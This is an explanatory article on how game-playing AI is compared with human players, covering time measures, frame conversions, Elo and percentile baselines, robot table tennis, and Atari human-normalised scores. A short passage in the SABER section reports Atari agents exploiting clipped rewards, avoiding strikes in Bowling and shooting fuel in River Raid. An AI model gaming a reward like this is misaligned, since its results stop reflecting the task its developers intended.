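# Comparing game-playing AI with expert human players: human baselines and time-scaled comparisons

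## The players, the game and the clocks

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on games for about as long as the field has existed. The games include chess, Go, old Atari games and online strategy games. Sometimes a program plays a match against a person. More often it plays alone, and researchers compare its score with one that people set earlier. The human performance used for this comparison is called the human baseline. It comes from a stated group of people, the reference group, playing under stated conditions.

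Board games make the comparison fairly easy to arrange, because the players take turns and a chess clock can give both sides the same amount of time. Video games make it harder, because the game keeps moving without waiting for the player, at a speed the software sets. Whoever runs the software can speed the game up, stop it, or run thousands of copies at once, but a person plays one copy at its normal speed.

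OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. By the time it beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, it had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months, by the count in OpenAI (2019). Its professional opponents had each played for perhaps a decade. OpenAI Five had much less calendar time than they did but vastly more hours of play, and both sides had the same 59 minutes in the match itself. A comparison that gives both sides "the same time" therefore has to specify which of these it means.

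### Frames, simulators and agents

A video game advances in frames, which are still pictures shown fast enough to look like motion. Atari 2600 games run at 60 frames a second and Dota 2 runs at 30. Frames measure game time, so 60 frames of an Atari game are one second of play, even if a computer runs them in a hundredth of a second.

A simulator is the program that runs the game for an AI system. It works without a screen or joystick, so it doesn't have to run at a speed that suits people. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the simulator that became standard for Atari research. It produces 60 frames a second in real time and up to 6,000 at full speed.

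The machine player, or agent, rarely picks a new action on every frame. With frame skip, it picks one action and the simulator repeats it for the next few frames. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives four and five frames as the common settings. Skipping frames makes the learning problem simpler and the program faster. At four frames per action, an Atari agent makes 15 decisions per second of game time. OpenAI Five also acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times per second in Dota 2.

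Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent acts, the game returns a reward such as points or a win, and the learning program makes the actions that led to reward more likely. OpenAI Five learned this way by playing against itself. In early games its heroes walked aimlessly around the map, but after several days of training they followed basic human strategies (OpenAI, 2018).

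In a language-model agent, a large language model reads a description or a picture of the game and replies with an action, often in a game it has never practised. Software called the harness shows the model the game, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

### Four kinds of time

Reports on game-playing AI tend to conflate four measures of time. Game time in training is the amount of time, by the game's clock, that the agent played while learning. Game time in the test is the length of the measured game or match, also by the game's clock. Wall-clock time is the time that passes in the real world. Thinking time per decision, or decision latency, is the wall-clock time between observing the state of the game and returning an action.

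The table separates them for the OpenAI Five match. Most of the machine's figures come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the project's technical account. The professional's hours are an estimate by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, which the gaming site PCGamesN reported.

| | OpenAI Five | A professional player |
|---|---|---|
| Game time in training | about 45,000 years | 12,000 to 20,000 hours, or 1.4 to 2.3 years without a break |
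| Game time in the test | 59 minutes over two games | the same 59 minutes |
| Wall-clock time in training | 180 days of running, spread over ten months | perhaps a decade |
| Time to think per decision | about 0.13 seconds, the length of four frames | no fixed interval, but the game did not wait |

The professional's decade contains at most about two years of actual play, because people also sleep, eat and do other things, while the machine's 45,000 years are all play. In hours, the machine played about 394 million and the professional 12,000 to 20,000, so the machine played between 20,000 and 33,000 times as many. Brockman said the agents played "100 human lifetimes of experience" every day. That is right only if a lifetime means the hours it takes to turn professional. OpenAI was then reporting 180 years of play a day, which is between 79 and 131 times those hours but far short of 100 lifespans.

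Decision latency is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a score doesn't show how long an agent took to choose its moves. Some of the agents Bellemare and colleagues tested in 2012 searched ahead instead of learning, using the simulator to try out sequences of moves before committing to one. Each choice took around 15 seconds and covered five frames, a twelfth of a second of play. A five-minute game contains 3,600 such choices, so it took about 15 hours to finish.

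Language models have made response time an issue again. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed two models across six simple games. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that only scores a list of predefined choices, took about half a second. Their ranking depends on whether the game pauses while they respond. At Atari's 60 frames per second, 19 seconds is 1,140 frames. Seconds are an awkward unit, however, because the same model answers sooner on faster hardware, so *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses a "Token Clock", which advances the game by a fixed amount for every token, or fragment of text, that the model generates.

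### From frames to hours

Atari papers usually give the amount of training in frames. To turn frames into equivalent play time, the hours a person would need at normal speed to live through the same stretch of game, divide by the frame rate and then by the number of seconds in an hour:

equivalent hours = frames / (frames per second × 3,600)

Atari agents are usually trained on 200 million frames per game. At 60 frames a second, or 216,000 an hour, that is about 926 hours. Machado and colleagues express it as roughly 38 days of real-time play, which means playing around the clock. A person playing eight hours a day would need nearly four months.

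A smaller budget of 100,000 decisions became popular with researchers who wanted agents to learn from less data. With a frame skip of four, this is 400,000 frames, or about 1.85 hours of play. The 200-million-frame budget is 500 times as large, not 2,000 times, because 200 million counts frames and 100,000 counts decisions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), an early study on the smaller scale, used exactly 102,400 decisions, or 114 minutes.

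That mismatch is the most common way to get the conversion wrong. The appendix to *Go-Explore* (2019), a paper on Atari games in which rewards are rare, uses "game frames" for all the frames the simulator produces and "training frames" for those the agent sees and acts on. It warns that it can be hard to tell which of the two a published number refers to. If a reported 200 million frames were training frames at a skip of four, the equivalent play time would be about 3,700 hours instead of 926. Machado and colleagues recommend counting the skipped frames because how often an agent acts is part of its design. A person playing the game also plays through the skipped frames, which seems an equally good reason to count them.

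Outside Atari, "frame" can mean something else. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a browser strategy game with half-second turns. They define a frame as one game advancing by one turn. Two hundred million of those frames would be about 27,800 hours of play, thirty times the Atari figure. The same formula converts frames to hours if it uses each game's own rate, which is two frames a second for Generals.io and 60 for Atari.

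A typical Dota 2 game lasts 45 minutes, which is 81,000 frames at 30 frames a second and about 20,000 decisions. At that length, 45,000 years of play is roughly 500 million games.

### The speed factor

The speed factor, which is game time divided by wall-clock time, helps explain how 45,000 years of play can fit into ten months. A person at a console plays at a speed factor of 1. The 2012 Atari simulator at full speed produced 6,000 frames a second of a game meant to run at 60, which is a speed factor of 100. The agents that stopped for 15 seconds for each twelfth of a second of game time played at a speed factor of 1/180.

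OpenAI Five accumulated 45,000 years of play in ten calendar months, a factor of 54,000. Berner and colleagues explain that restarts and reversions to earlier versions left only 180 days of actual training in that period. Over those days the factor was about 91,000, or 250 years of play per day. Either figure is defensible if it is given with the time period used to calculate it.

Both figures come from running many games at once, each at about half normal speed, so a 45-minute game took about an hour and a half. Berner and colleagues had found that at half speed they could run slightly more than twice as many games in parallel, which produced more play in total. An article on the World Economic Forum's *An AI taught itself to play a video game* page wrongly attributes the 45,000 years to the computer's speed, saying it let the AI finish in a few seconds a game that takes people minutes or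 hours. Dividing 91,000 by one half suggests about 180,000 games running side by side, which fits Berner and colleagues' description of simulation across "hundreds of thousands of instances".

So the 54,000 is a sum over parallel copies, which has no human equivalent. The agent learned from a huge number of games at once. Training combined their results into one set of network parameters every few seconds or minutes. The agent never had to react 54,000 times faster than a human player, and it did not play one long sequence of games in which each began with the lessons of the last.

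Pooling also makes it unclear what counts as one player's experience. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) turned OpenAI's 180 years a day into 900 by counting each of the five bots separately. This has some justification, because in the system that Berner and colleagues describe, identical copies of one network controlled all five heroes. One learner therefore received five players' worth of experience from each game, and more when it played both sides. A human professional's total includes only the hours they played themselves. The usual figure of 45,000 years measures game time, so counting per player would make the gap between machine and professional at least five times wider.

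Newer simulators reach much higher totals, again mostly by running more copies of the game. Straka and colleagues' simulator handles 42.8 million turns a second on a single graphics chip. People play two turns a second, so the speed factor is about 21 million. But the chip runs 262,144 games at once, and each advances at only 82 times normal speed. The players in that test moved at random, and an agent that has to run a network before every move will be slower. For Atari-style games, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) reports at least a million steps a second on one chip, a speed factor of about 17,000 if a step is one frame and 67,000 if it is four.

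A speed factor is nearly impossible to interpret unless the reader also knows how many games were running at once and whether the figure describes training or the test. For example, OpenAI Five trained at a speed factor of 54,000 but played its match at a factor of 1.

### What a comparison may be asking

Once we distinguish the clocks, we can separate at least three questions that someone might want to answer by comparing a machine with a person. Each question needs a different human baseline.

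To judge who plays better now, we don't need to consider how the human or the machine trained. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) observe in *Leveling the Playing Field* that between people, extra knowledge and experience count as part of a player's skill, while the same advantage in a machine can look unfair. The baseline has to come from people of a stated level, playing at the game's normal speed. OpenAI Five's match against the champions was a test of this kind.

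A comparison of how fast people and AI learn should follow human beginners from their first minute of play and measure both sides' experience in the same unit. A champion's score is the wrong baseline because it comes late in learning. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) compared people's first 15 minutes on games that were new to them with an agent's scores after 46, 115 and 920 hours. Those hours are 10, 25 and 200 million frames, converted as above and rounded down. OpenAI Five does badly on learning speed, since it played for at least 20,000 times as many hours as a professional.

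Comparing judgement under equal limits means holding speed and access to information level, so the baseline has to come from people who played under the machine's conditions. If the game pauses while the agent thinks, it should pause for the people too. Even when the clocks are equal, access to information may not be. In the 2019 match the game ran at the same speed for everyone, but OpenAI Five received the position and health of every visible unit at once, as numbers, while a human player has to look around the map and click. Canaan and colleagues also list differences in computing power, fatigue, nerves and common sense, and conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine that was more or less a human being. They are probably right, but someone designing a test can still choose a few limits, hold them equal for both sides, and report the remaining differences.

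## How the skill of human players is defined

"Human level" in a game can mean the skill of anyone from a beginner to the world champion. Researchers usually define the level by a rating, a percentile on an online ladder, a profession or title, hours of experience, a record score, or a panel of people who have never played the game. The choice can determine the result of the comparison, because the same program may beat nearly everyone in one group and lose to most people in another.

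| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | how often a player beats others in the same pool | how that pool compares with any other |
| Ladder percentile | a player's place among the people on the ladder | who is on the ladder and who isn't |
| Profession, title or prize money | success in serious competition | how much competition the game attracts |
| Hours of experience | exposure to the game | how much the player learned from it |
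| World record | the best result anyone has managed | what a very good player normally does |
| Panel of first-time players | how people cope with an unfamiliar game | skill that comes from practice |

Prize money depends mostly on how many people watch a game, so a professional in a popular game has had to beat far more competitors than the best player of a game with no sponsors. Hours played are easy to count but don't reliably indicate skill, since many people play as much as professionals do without becoming one. World records keep rising as more people try to break them, so they are a much harder test for an Atari agent than the scores many Atari papers use, which come from one professional games tester.

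### Elo and other ratings

A rating summarises a player's results against other rated players. The best-known system is Elo, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Suppose A has a rating of 1,900 and B has 1,700. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. A should take about 76 points from 100 games. A gap of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91.

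After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant, typically 10 for grandmasters. With K = 10, player A, whose expected score against B is 0.76, would gain 2.4 points for a win and lose 7.6 for a loss. Over many games, the ratings settle near values that predict the results.

The formula can also convert a match score into a rating gap. In 1997, in one of the matches that Canaan and colleagues review, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue scored 58% of the points, which corresponds to a gap of about 58 Elo points in its favour. But six games are too few to estimate the gap reliably. If Deep Blue had lost one of the games it won, the same calculation would put Kasparov about 58 points ahead.

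The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same. The International Chess Federation's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) accordingly describe the scale as "an arbitrary one". We can learn very little from a rating of 2,000 unless we know who else is in the pool.

Online games use a similar number, the matchmaking rating or MMR, to pair players of about equal strength. In a team game, the software infers each person's strength from the results of whole teams, which are often made up of strangers. The individual MMRs of a professional team's five players don't measure how much the team gains from having practised together.

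Go players traditionally use ranks. Amateurs start at around 30 kyu, improve to 1 kyu, and then move up from 1 dan. The difference between two players' ranks is roughly the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game, whereas Elo points have no such equivalent on the board. Professional dan grades form a separate series. Players almost never lose these grades, so a 9-dan professional may be well past their best.

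### Ratings from different pools

Chess has several large rating pools, and their ratings don't match. FIDE uses Elo, while the popular sites Chess.com and Lichess use different versions of Glicko, a later system that also tracks how reliable each rating is. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains that new players there start at 1,500. FIDE adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1,800 to a newcomer's results when it calculates their first rating, according to ChessBase India's *The new FIDE Rating and Title Regulations were approved*. Lichess points out that ratings still wouldn't match under a shared system, because they would come from different groups of players.

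Adding a constant to Lichess ratings does not make them comparable to Chess.com ratings. Chessiverse, a site that offers chess bots, reports that Lichess ratings are generally higher than Chess.com ratings at the lower levels, about the same near 2,100, and lower at the top. Its example is Eric Rosen, who had a blitz rating of 2,859 on Chess.com and 2,581 on Lichess. On a single Elo scale, that 278-point gap would give the higher-rated player an expected score of 83%, but here both ratings belong to the same person.

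Ratings can also shift within a pool because the rules change. Until October 2025, FIDE treated any gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so a grandmaster gained at least 0.8 points for beating even a very weak opponent, or 40 points for fifty such wins. FIDE now applies the full gap to players rated 2,650 or more, about 70 grandmasters according to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations*. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a 2,650 player who beats a 1,900 player and gains nothing, because FIDE's tables put the expected score at 100% (the formula above gives 98.7%).

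The time control matters for similar reasons. FIDE keeps separate ratings for standard, rapid and blitz chess, since some people play much better slowly than quickly. This effect is larger in comparisons with machines. A chess program that examines millions of positions a second loses less strength than a person does when there is less time, so its blitz results against people will tend to overstate how well it would do in slower games. Blitz can also understate the skill of a slow language model. The reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response would run out of time on its tenth move of a three-minute game.

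Programs that play mostly against other programs form another rating pool. Their ratings can be hundreds of points higher than the human champion's, but without enough games against people, there is no good way to tell how much of that gap reflects a difference in skill.

### Percentiles and their populations

To interpret a player's percentile, readers need to know which group the player is compared with, even though a percentile looks easier to interpret than a rating. A player at the 99th percentile is better than 99% of the people in that group.

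In a hypothetical country with 200 million adults, 20 million own a certain game, and 2 million of them play ranked matches, the competitive games that count towards a position on the ladder. For simplicity, every ranked player in this example is better than every unranked owner, and every owner is better than every non-owner.

| Population | Size | People in the top 1% | Where the weakest of them stands on the ranked ladder |
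|---|---|---|---|
| Active ranked players | 2 million | 20,000 | just inside the top 1% |
| Everyone who owns the game | 20 million | 200,000 | just inside the top 10% |
| All adults | 200 million | 2 million | last |

In this invented example, even the lowest-ranked player in the country is in the top 1% of adults. The same effect exists in any game that most people don't play. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a rank above 99.8% of officially ranked StarCraft II players, which is far harder than outperforming 99.8% of all adults.

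Even the top 1% of ranked players vary widely in skill. In 2018, OpenAI's Dota 2 system beat a team of semi-professionals whom Canaan and colleagues place in the 99th percentile of skill, and later that year it lost to professionals, who were also in the top 1%. On a ladder of 2 million players, the top 1% is 20,000 people, and nearly all the skill differences that matter in a professional match are among the best few hundred.

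The most widely used general scheme defines its levels by percentile. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI" as a way of describing progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scheme rates both how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Its performance levels are:

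- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional, originally named Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

*Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey of ways to measure AI agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), still uses the same percentiles.

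How good an Expert has to be depends on who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues compare AI only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would leave out people who can't read or aren't fluent in English. That is sensible for writing, where there is a fairly natural line between having the skill and lacking it, but games have no such line. If the skilled adults in our imaginary country are the ranked players, an Expert has to be among the best 200,000. If they are everyone who owns the game, an Expert only has to be among the best 2 million, which includes even the lowest-ranked player.

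The scheme is also coarse at the top. Morris and colleagues list Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as Exceptional, and the later programs AlphaZero and Stockfish as Superhuman, though they call these placements approximate. Exceptional starts at the 99th percentile and Superhuman requires beating everyone, so a strong amateur, an average professional and a narrowly beaten world champion would all be at the same level as Deep Blue.

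A more recent proposal from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses a much broader population. It recommends comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the percentage it outperforms. This sample seems right for the abilities the paper aims to measure, such as memory and attention, which nearly everyone has. For a specialised game, it would give something like the bottom row of the table, where anyone who plays regularly is near the top.

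### Skill tiers in table tennis

In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind robot arm against human players. To rate potential opponents, a professional coach, who was also one of the paper's authors, first played against 59 volunteers, some of them from a local club, and sorted them into beginner, intermediate, advanced and advanced+ players.

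The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire about their experience, which the coach did not see before rating them. The answers broadly matched the ratings. Beginners had typically played for less than a year and less than once a month. Intermediate players had usually played for more than a year, and at least weekly, but like the beginners they had little or no coaching. All the advanced players had played for more than three years and had some coaching, and the advanced+ group had played longer and entered more tournaments. This is decent evidence that the tiers reflected real differences in skill, although the coach may have already known some of the club players.

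The robot then played 29 of the volunteers. It won every match against beginners, 55% against intermediate players and none against the two higher tiers. Its share of the points fell more gradually, from 72% to 50% to 34%. D'Ambrosio and colleagues concluded that it played at an amateur intermediate level. The results by tier support that conclusion much better than the overall win rate of 45%, which depends on whom they invited and would have been 100% if they had invited only beginners.

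Still, the tiers describe how people played against a coach under normal conditions. Against the robot, they used an unfamiliar paddle. The robot couldn't serve, so the human always served and could not win a point until the robot had returned the ball. The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate opponent. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suspect that people were still getting used to these conditions. If so, the "intermediate" opponents were not playing at an intermediate level at first.

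Sony AI chose stronger opponents for its robot, Ace, and described them differently. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) reports that Ace beat three of five "elite" players in April 2025. Bezmalinović, in *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, reports that "elite" meant more than ten years of play and around 20 hours of training a week. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* adds that the elite players had competed in regional or national championships in Japan, and that the professionals played in the Japanese professional league. Sony's elite players can't be compared exactly with DeepMind's advanced+ players, because the two groups never played each other.

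By April 2026, an improved Ace had beaten seven professionals with current or past world rankings. The results in Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) show that a ranking can mislead when the pool of ranked players isn't stated. Ace beat Miu Hirano, whose best world ranking was 5th on the women's list, and lost to a player named Ono, whose best was 296th on the men's list.

Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only about 50th among men. The guess about men looks generous, because none of the four men Ace faced had ever ranked higher than 99th, and Ace won all of its matches against only one of them. It won half of its matches against another, a third of its matches against another and none against Ono. Ace played few matches, and all the opponents were meeting the robot for the first time, which probably helped it.

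### The best of ten people

If ranked players or professionals are hard to find, as they will be for a new game, researchers may recruit a small panel and use its best score as the expert baseline. This usually doesn't work, because a panel of ten randomly chosen people has only about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of including anyone in the top 1%.

The best of ten random adults will on average be at about the 91st percentile. In our imaginary country, that is someone who owns the game but has never played a ranked match. A study needs 69 people to have an even chance of including someone from the top 1%, and 299 to have a 95% chance. Recruiting from a club or a ladder improves the odds, but then the panel is no longer a random sample, and the researchers should say so.

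A panel's top score also includes luck. If ten people each play once, the winner is probably a good player who also had a good day, and might score lower on a second try. A larger panel will tend to produce a higher maximum even if its members are no better on average. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring an AI system to match the best person in their sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

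Some panels combine people's results in a way that sets an even higher bar. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles whose leaderboard lists human performance as 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this figure means at least two people solved each task, at least in part, out of the nine or ten who typically tried it. On the tasks used to score AI systems, the average participant succeeded about 53% of the time or less. An AI system that scored 60% would therefore beat the average participant but still be far below the human performance listed on the leaderboard.

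Ordinary people can produce the 100% figure. If ten people each have an independent 50% chance of solving any given task, at least two of them will solve about 99% of the tasks. The designers also dropped every task that fewer than two people solved, which brought the figure to 100%. Some very hard tasks will have stayed in by chance, because a task that only one person in nine can solve has about a 26% chance of being solved by at least two people in a panel of nine.

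The 53% figure might have been higher if participants had been required to work on every puzzle. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones.

### Gamers, non-gamers and newcomers

Choosing which humans to compare with a system built for Dota 2 is fairly straightforward, but the choice is much harder for a general model, such as a language model that has read about thousands of games and now has to play one.

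People who favour comparing a model's play with that of gamers argue that this is consistent with how we judge a model's code, which we compare with the work of programmers. If we compared it with the work of people picked at random, most of whom can't program at all, models would have counted as superhuman programmers long ago. Morris and colleagues also compare models with people who have the relevant skill when they assess skills in general.

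The reply is that the two cases differ in training. Developers train models heavily on code before anyone compares them with programmers. If a model has had no comparable practice at games, the test measures how well it applies what it learned elsewhere, and the natural counterpart is a capable adult who has never played video games. An experienced gamer has spent years learning how games work, and gamers tend to pick up new ones much faster than other people. I think this reply works for models that haven't practiced games, but developers can train models on games too, so each model's training needs to be checked.

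A third option is to use people who have never seen the game, as ARC-AGI-3 does with its panel of first-time players. Neither side has practised, so the comparison measures how well each copes with a new game. But this doesn't settle the earlier disagreement, because a lifelong gamer and someone who has never held a controller can both be first-time players. It is also hard to be sure that a model is new to a commercial game, since its training data may include the manual, walkthroughs and fan-written wiki, none of which the human beginner has read.

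One remedy is to let human players read the same material as the AI. Burnell and colleagues ask that humans and AI get the same instructions and the same access to tools. Similarly, Morris and colleagues would rather compare self-driving cars with drivers who have modern safety aids than with drivers who have none. Most people who get stuck in a complicated game look up the answer, so a baseline from players without access to a wiki may understate what people ordinarily achieve.

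Sources also disagree about how high the standard should be. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* objects to definitions of general intelligence that most people would fail, partly because such definitions make rapid progress seem far off. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets its standard at a "well-educated adult", which is below an expert but above many people. Neither standard specifies how much experience the human player should have with the game, since a well-educated adult may have played it for thousands of hours or not at all.

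The objection is a good one against using professionals to define general intelligence, but it is weaker when the claim is that a model plays a game well, because most people don't play most games well. A study that recruits both gamers and non-gamers, all new to the game, can at least measure how much a gaming background helps. If a model then scores between the two groups, reporting that it beats the non-gamers and loses to the gamers is more useful than calling it "human level".

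## Fixed human scores on Atari games

Most claims that an AI system plays Atari games at "human level" compare it with one professional games tester. In February 2015, DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), a reinforcement-learning program that learned 49 Atari games from only the screen image and the score. DeepMind also had the tester play these games, and researchers have reused the tester's scores as their human baseline ever since, usually without testing any people themselves.

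### One games tester

The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes, or runs of the game, lasting at most five minutes each. The baseline is the tester's average score over those episodes. The tester used the same emulator as DQN, at the normal 60 frames a second, and could not pause the game or save and reload it. DeepMind turned the sound off because DQN received only images.

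After the equivalent of about 38 days of practice on each game, DQN played 30 episodes of each under the same five-minute limit. It chose an action 15 times a second, while DeepMind estimated that a person can press the fire button about ten times a second at most. DeepMind limited the random player, whose score sets the bottom of the scale, to that rate, but did not limit DQN to it. DQN reached more than 75% of the tester's level on 29 of the 49 games.

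DeepMind called the tester a professional, but later papers describe the same baseline differently. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) treats it as average human performance, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) calls it a beginner's. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a two-hour baseline, which is probably the fairest label, because the tester played games for a living but had only about two hours of practice at each of these.

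### The human-normalised score

Atari games score on very different scales, so DeepMind converted each result to a percentage. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a blog post about DQN, gives the formula:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 and the tester scores 100. DQN's highest percentage was on Video Pinball, where random play scored 16,257 points, the tester 17,298 and DQN 42,684:

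100 × (42,684 − 16,257) / (17,298 − 16,257) = 100 × 26,427 / 1,041 = 2,539%

DQN scored about two and a half times as many points as the tester, but the formula puts it at 25 times human level because the tester barely beat random play. The tester's margin was presumably small because a pinball keeps hitting bumpers no matter who is playing. If the tester had scored just 1,000 points more, DQN's result would have been 1,295%, or about 13 times human level.

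In Skiing, by contrast, even a perfect agent would score only 108% on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%. Badia and colleagues list the tester's score as −4,336.9, random play as −17,098.1 and the best possible score as −3,272.

The tester's reported scores also vary between papers. DeepMind's 2015 paper lists 1,496 points for the tester on Assault, a shooting game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) credits its reference scores to that paper but lists 742, and *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists 628.9. DQN scored 3,359 and random play scored 222.4, so DQN's human-normalised score is 246%, 604% or 772%, depending on which tester score a researcher uses.

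### Mean, median and geometric mean

Researchers usually combine the percentages from all the games into one number, and the choice of average can decide which agent comes first. Here are three invented agents playing five games:

| | Scores on the five games (%) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20, 20, 50, 100, 10,000 | 2,038 | 50 | 115 | 58 |
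| Agent B | 1, 1, 400, 400, 400 | 240 | 400 | 36 | 60 |
| Agent C | 150, 150, 150, 150, 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 100 |

Agent A has the highest mean because of a single game. Agent B has the highest median, since the median depends only on the middle score and B can fail two games without lowering it. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. Halving the score on any one game lowers it by the same proportion, so Agent C ranks first because its scores are consistent.

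Another advantage of the geometric mean is that agents would rank the same if the tester had done better on one game, whereas a ranking by ordinary mean could change. Every agent's percentage on that game would shrink by the same factor, so all their geometric means would shrink by the same proportion. But a single score of zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, and it doesn't work with negative scores. Atari agents sometimes play no better than random, which is probably why papers rarely use the geometric mean.

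A capped mean counts every score above 100% as 100%. Badia and colleagues used one to compare their agent, Agent57, with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. MuZero had the higher mean (5,662% versus 4,766%) and the higher median (2,382% versus 1,933%), but Agent57 had the higher capped mean (100% versus 90%). MuZero scored 27,469% on Beam Rider, which alone adds 482 percentage points to its mean over 57 games, but it did no better than random play on Venture.

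The capped mean is the best of these for checking whether an agent can play every game decently, but it is useless for comparing two agents that both can. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) and the optimality gap (the average shortfall below 100%). Reporting several summaries seems sensible, since each leaves out some information.

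### World records, time limits and sticky actions

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a stricter set of rules called SABER, the Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning algorithms. They kept the formula but replaced the tester's score with the human world record, which they found for 58 of their 61 games. On the old scale, where the tester scores 100%, the median world record is about 4,400% and the mean is about 99,300%.

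Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, was among the best general Atari agents when it was tested against human records. Its published median had been about 200% of the human tester's level. Measured against the records, the same results had a median of 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record on only two games.

Scores also depend on the time limit for each episode. Some researchers stopped episodes after five minutes and others after 30. On easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and about six times as high with the longer limit. Several leading agents had nearly identical scores on such games because they all ran out of time. SABER removes the limit, apart from a practical maximum of 100 hours, but ends an episode if the agent goes five minutes without any reward.

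This table shows the effect on Rainbow and on Rainbow-IQN, the improved version that Toromanoff and colleagues built. The percentages are medians on the world-record scale.

| Time limit | Rainbow | Records beaten | Rainbow-IQN | Records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

SABER also adds randomness. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same button presses always produce the same game, and an agent could in principle memorise a winning sequence without looking at the screen. With "sticky actions", which Machado and colleagues had recommended, the emulator repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one.

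When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, its median fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, a drop almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under matching rules. But they also stopped telling the agent when it lost a life and made it choose from all 18 joystick actions, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from sticky actions. The human tester never had to play with sticky actions, so the old baseline is slightly too hard for agents that do.

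Toromanoff and colleagues concluded that earlier claims of "expert or superhuman" performance might not be accurate, and that general learning programs were far from the best human play. They described some basic failures. Training capped every reward at one point, so in Bowling the agent learned to knock down pins one by one and avoid strikes. In River Raid it shot fuel containers for points, although collecting them would have let it play longer.

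### Agent57 and its successors

Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human tester on all 57 games in the standard set. It passed the tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) cut this to 390 million frames, or 75 days, with an agent called MEME.

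The table uses their figures for the final results. Their mean and median for MuZero are lower than those in Badia and colleagues' comparison, apparently because the two teams used different versions of the MuZero paper.

| Agent | Frames per game | Equivalent play time | Games above the tester | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 51 of 57 | 4,998% | 2,041% |
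| Agent57 | 90 billion | 47.5 years | 57 of 57 | 4,766% | 1,933% |
| MEME | 1 billion | 193 days | 57 of 57 | 4,087% | 1,185% |

By 2022, then, the tester's scores could no longer separate the best agents, except by how quickly they got there. (Researchers now often use the same scores for agents that have only two hours to learn.)

World records were still much harder to beat. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent, LBC, for a billion frames per game. LBC's mean human-normalised score was 10,078%, about twice Agent57's, but it beat the human world record on only 24 of the 57 games.

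Fan and colleagues also found that results depend on which score is reported. Badia and colleagues reported the highest score that Agent57 reached at any point in training. Under the same rule, LBC had a median of 1,934%, just above Agent57's.

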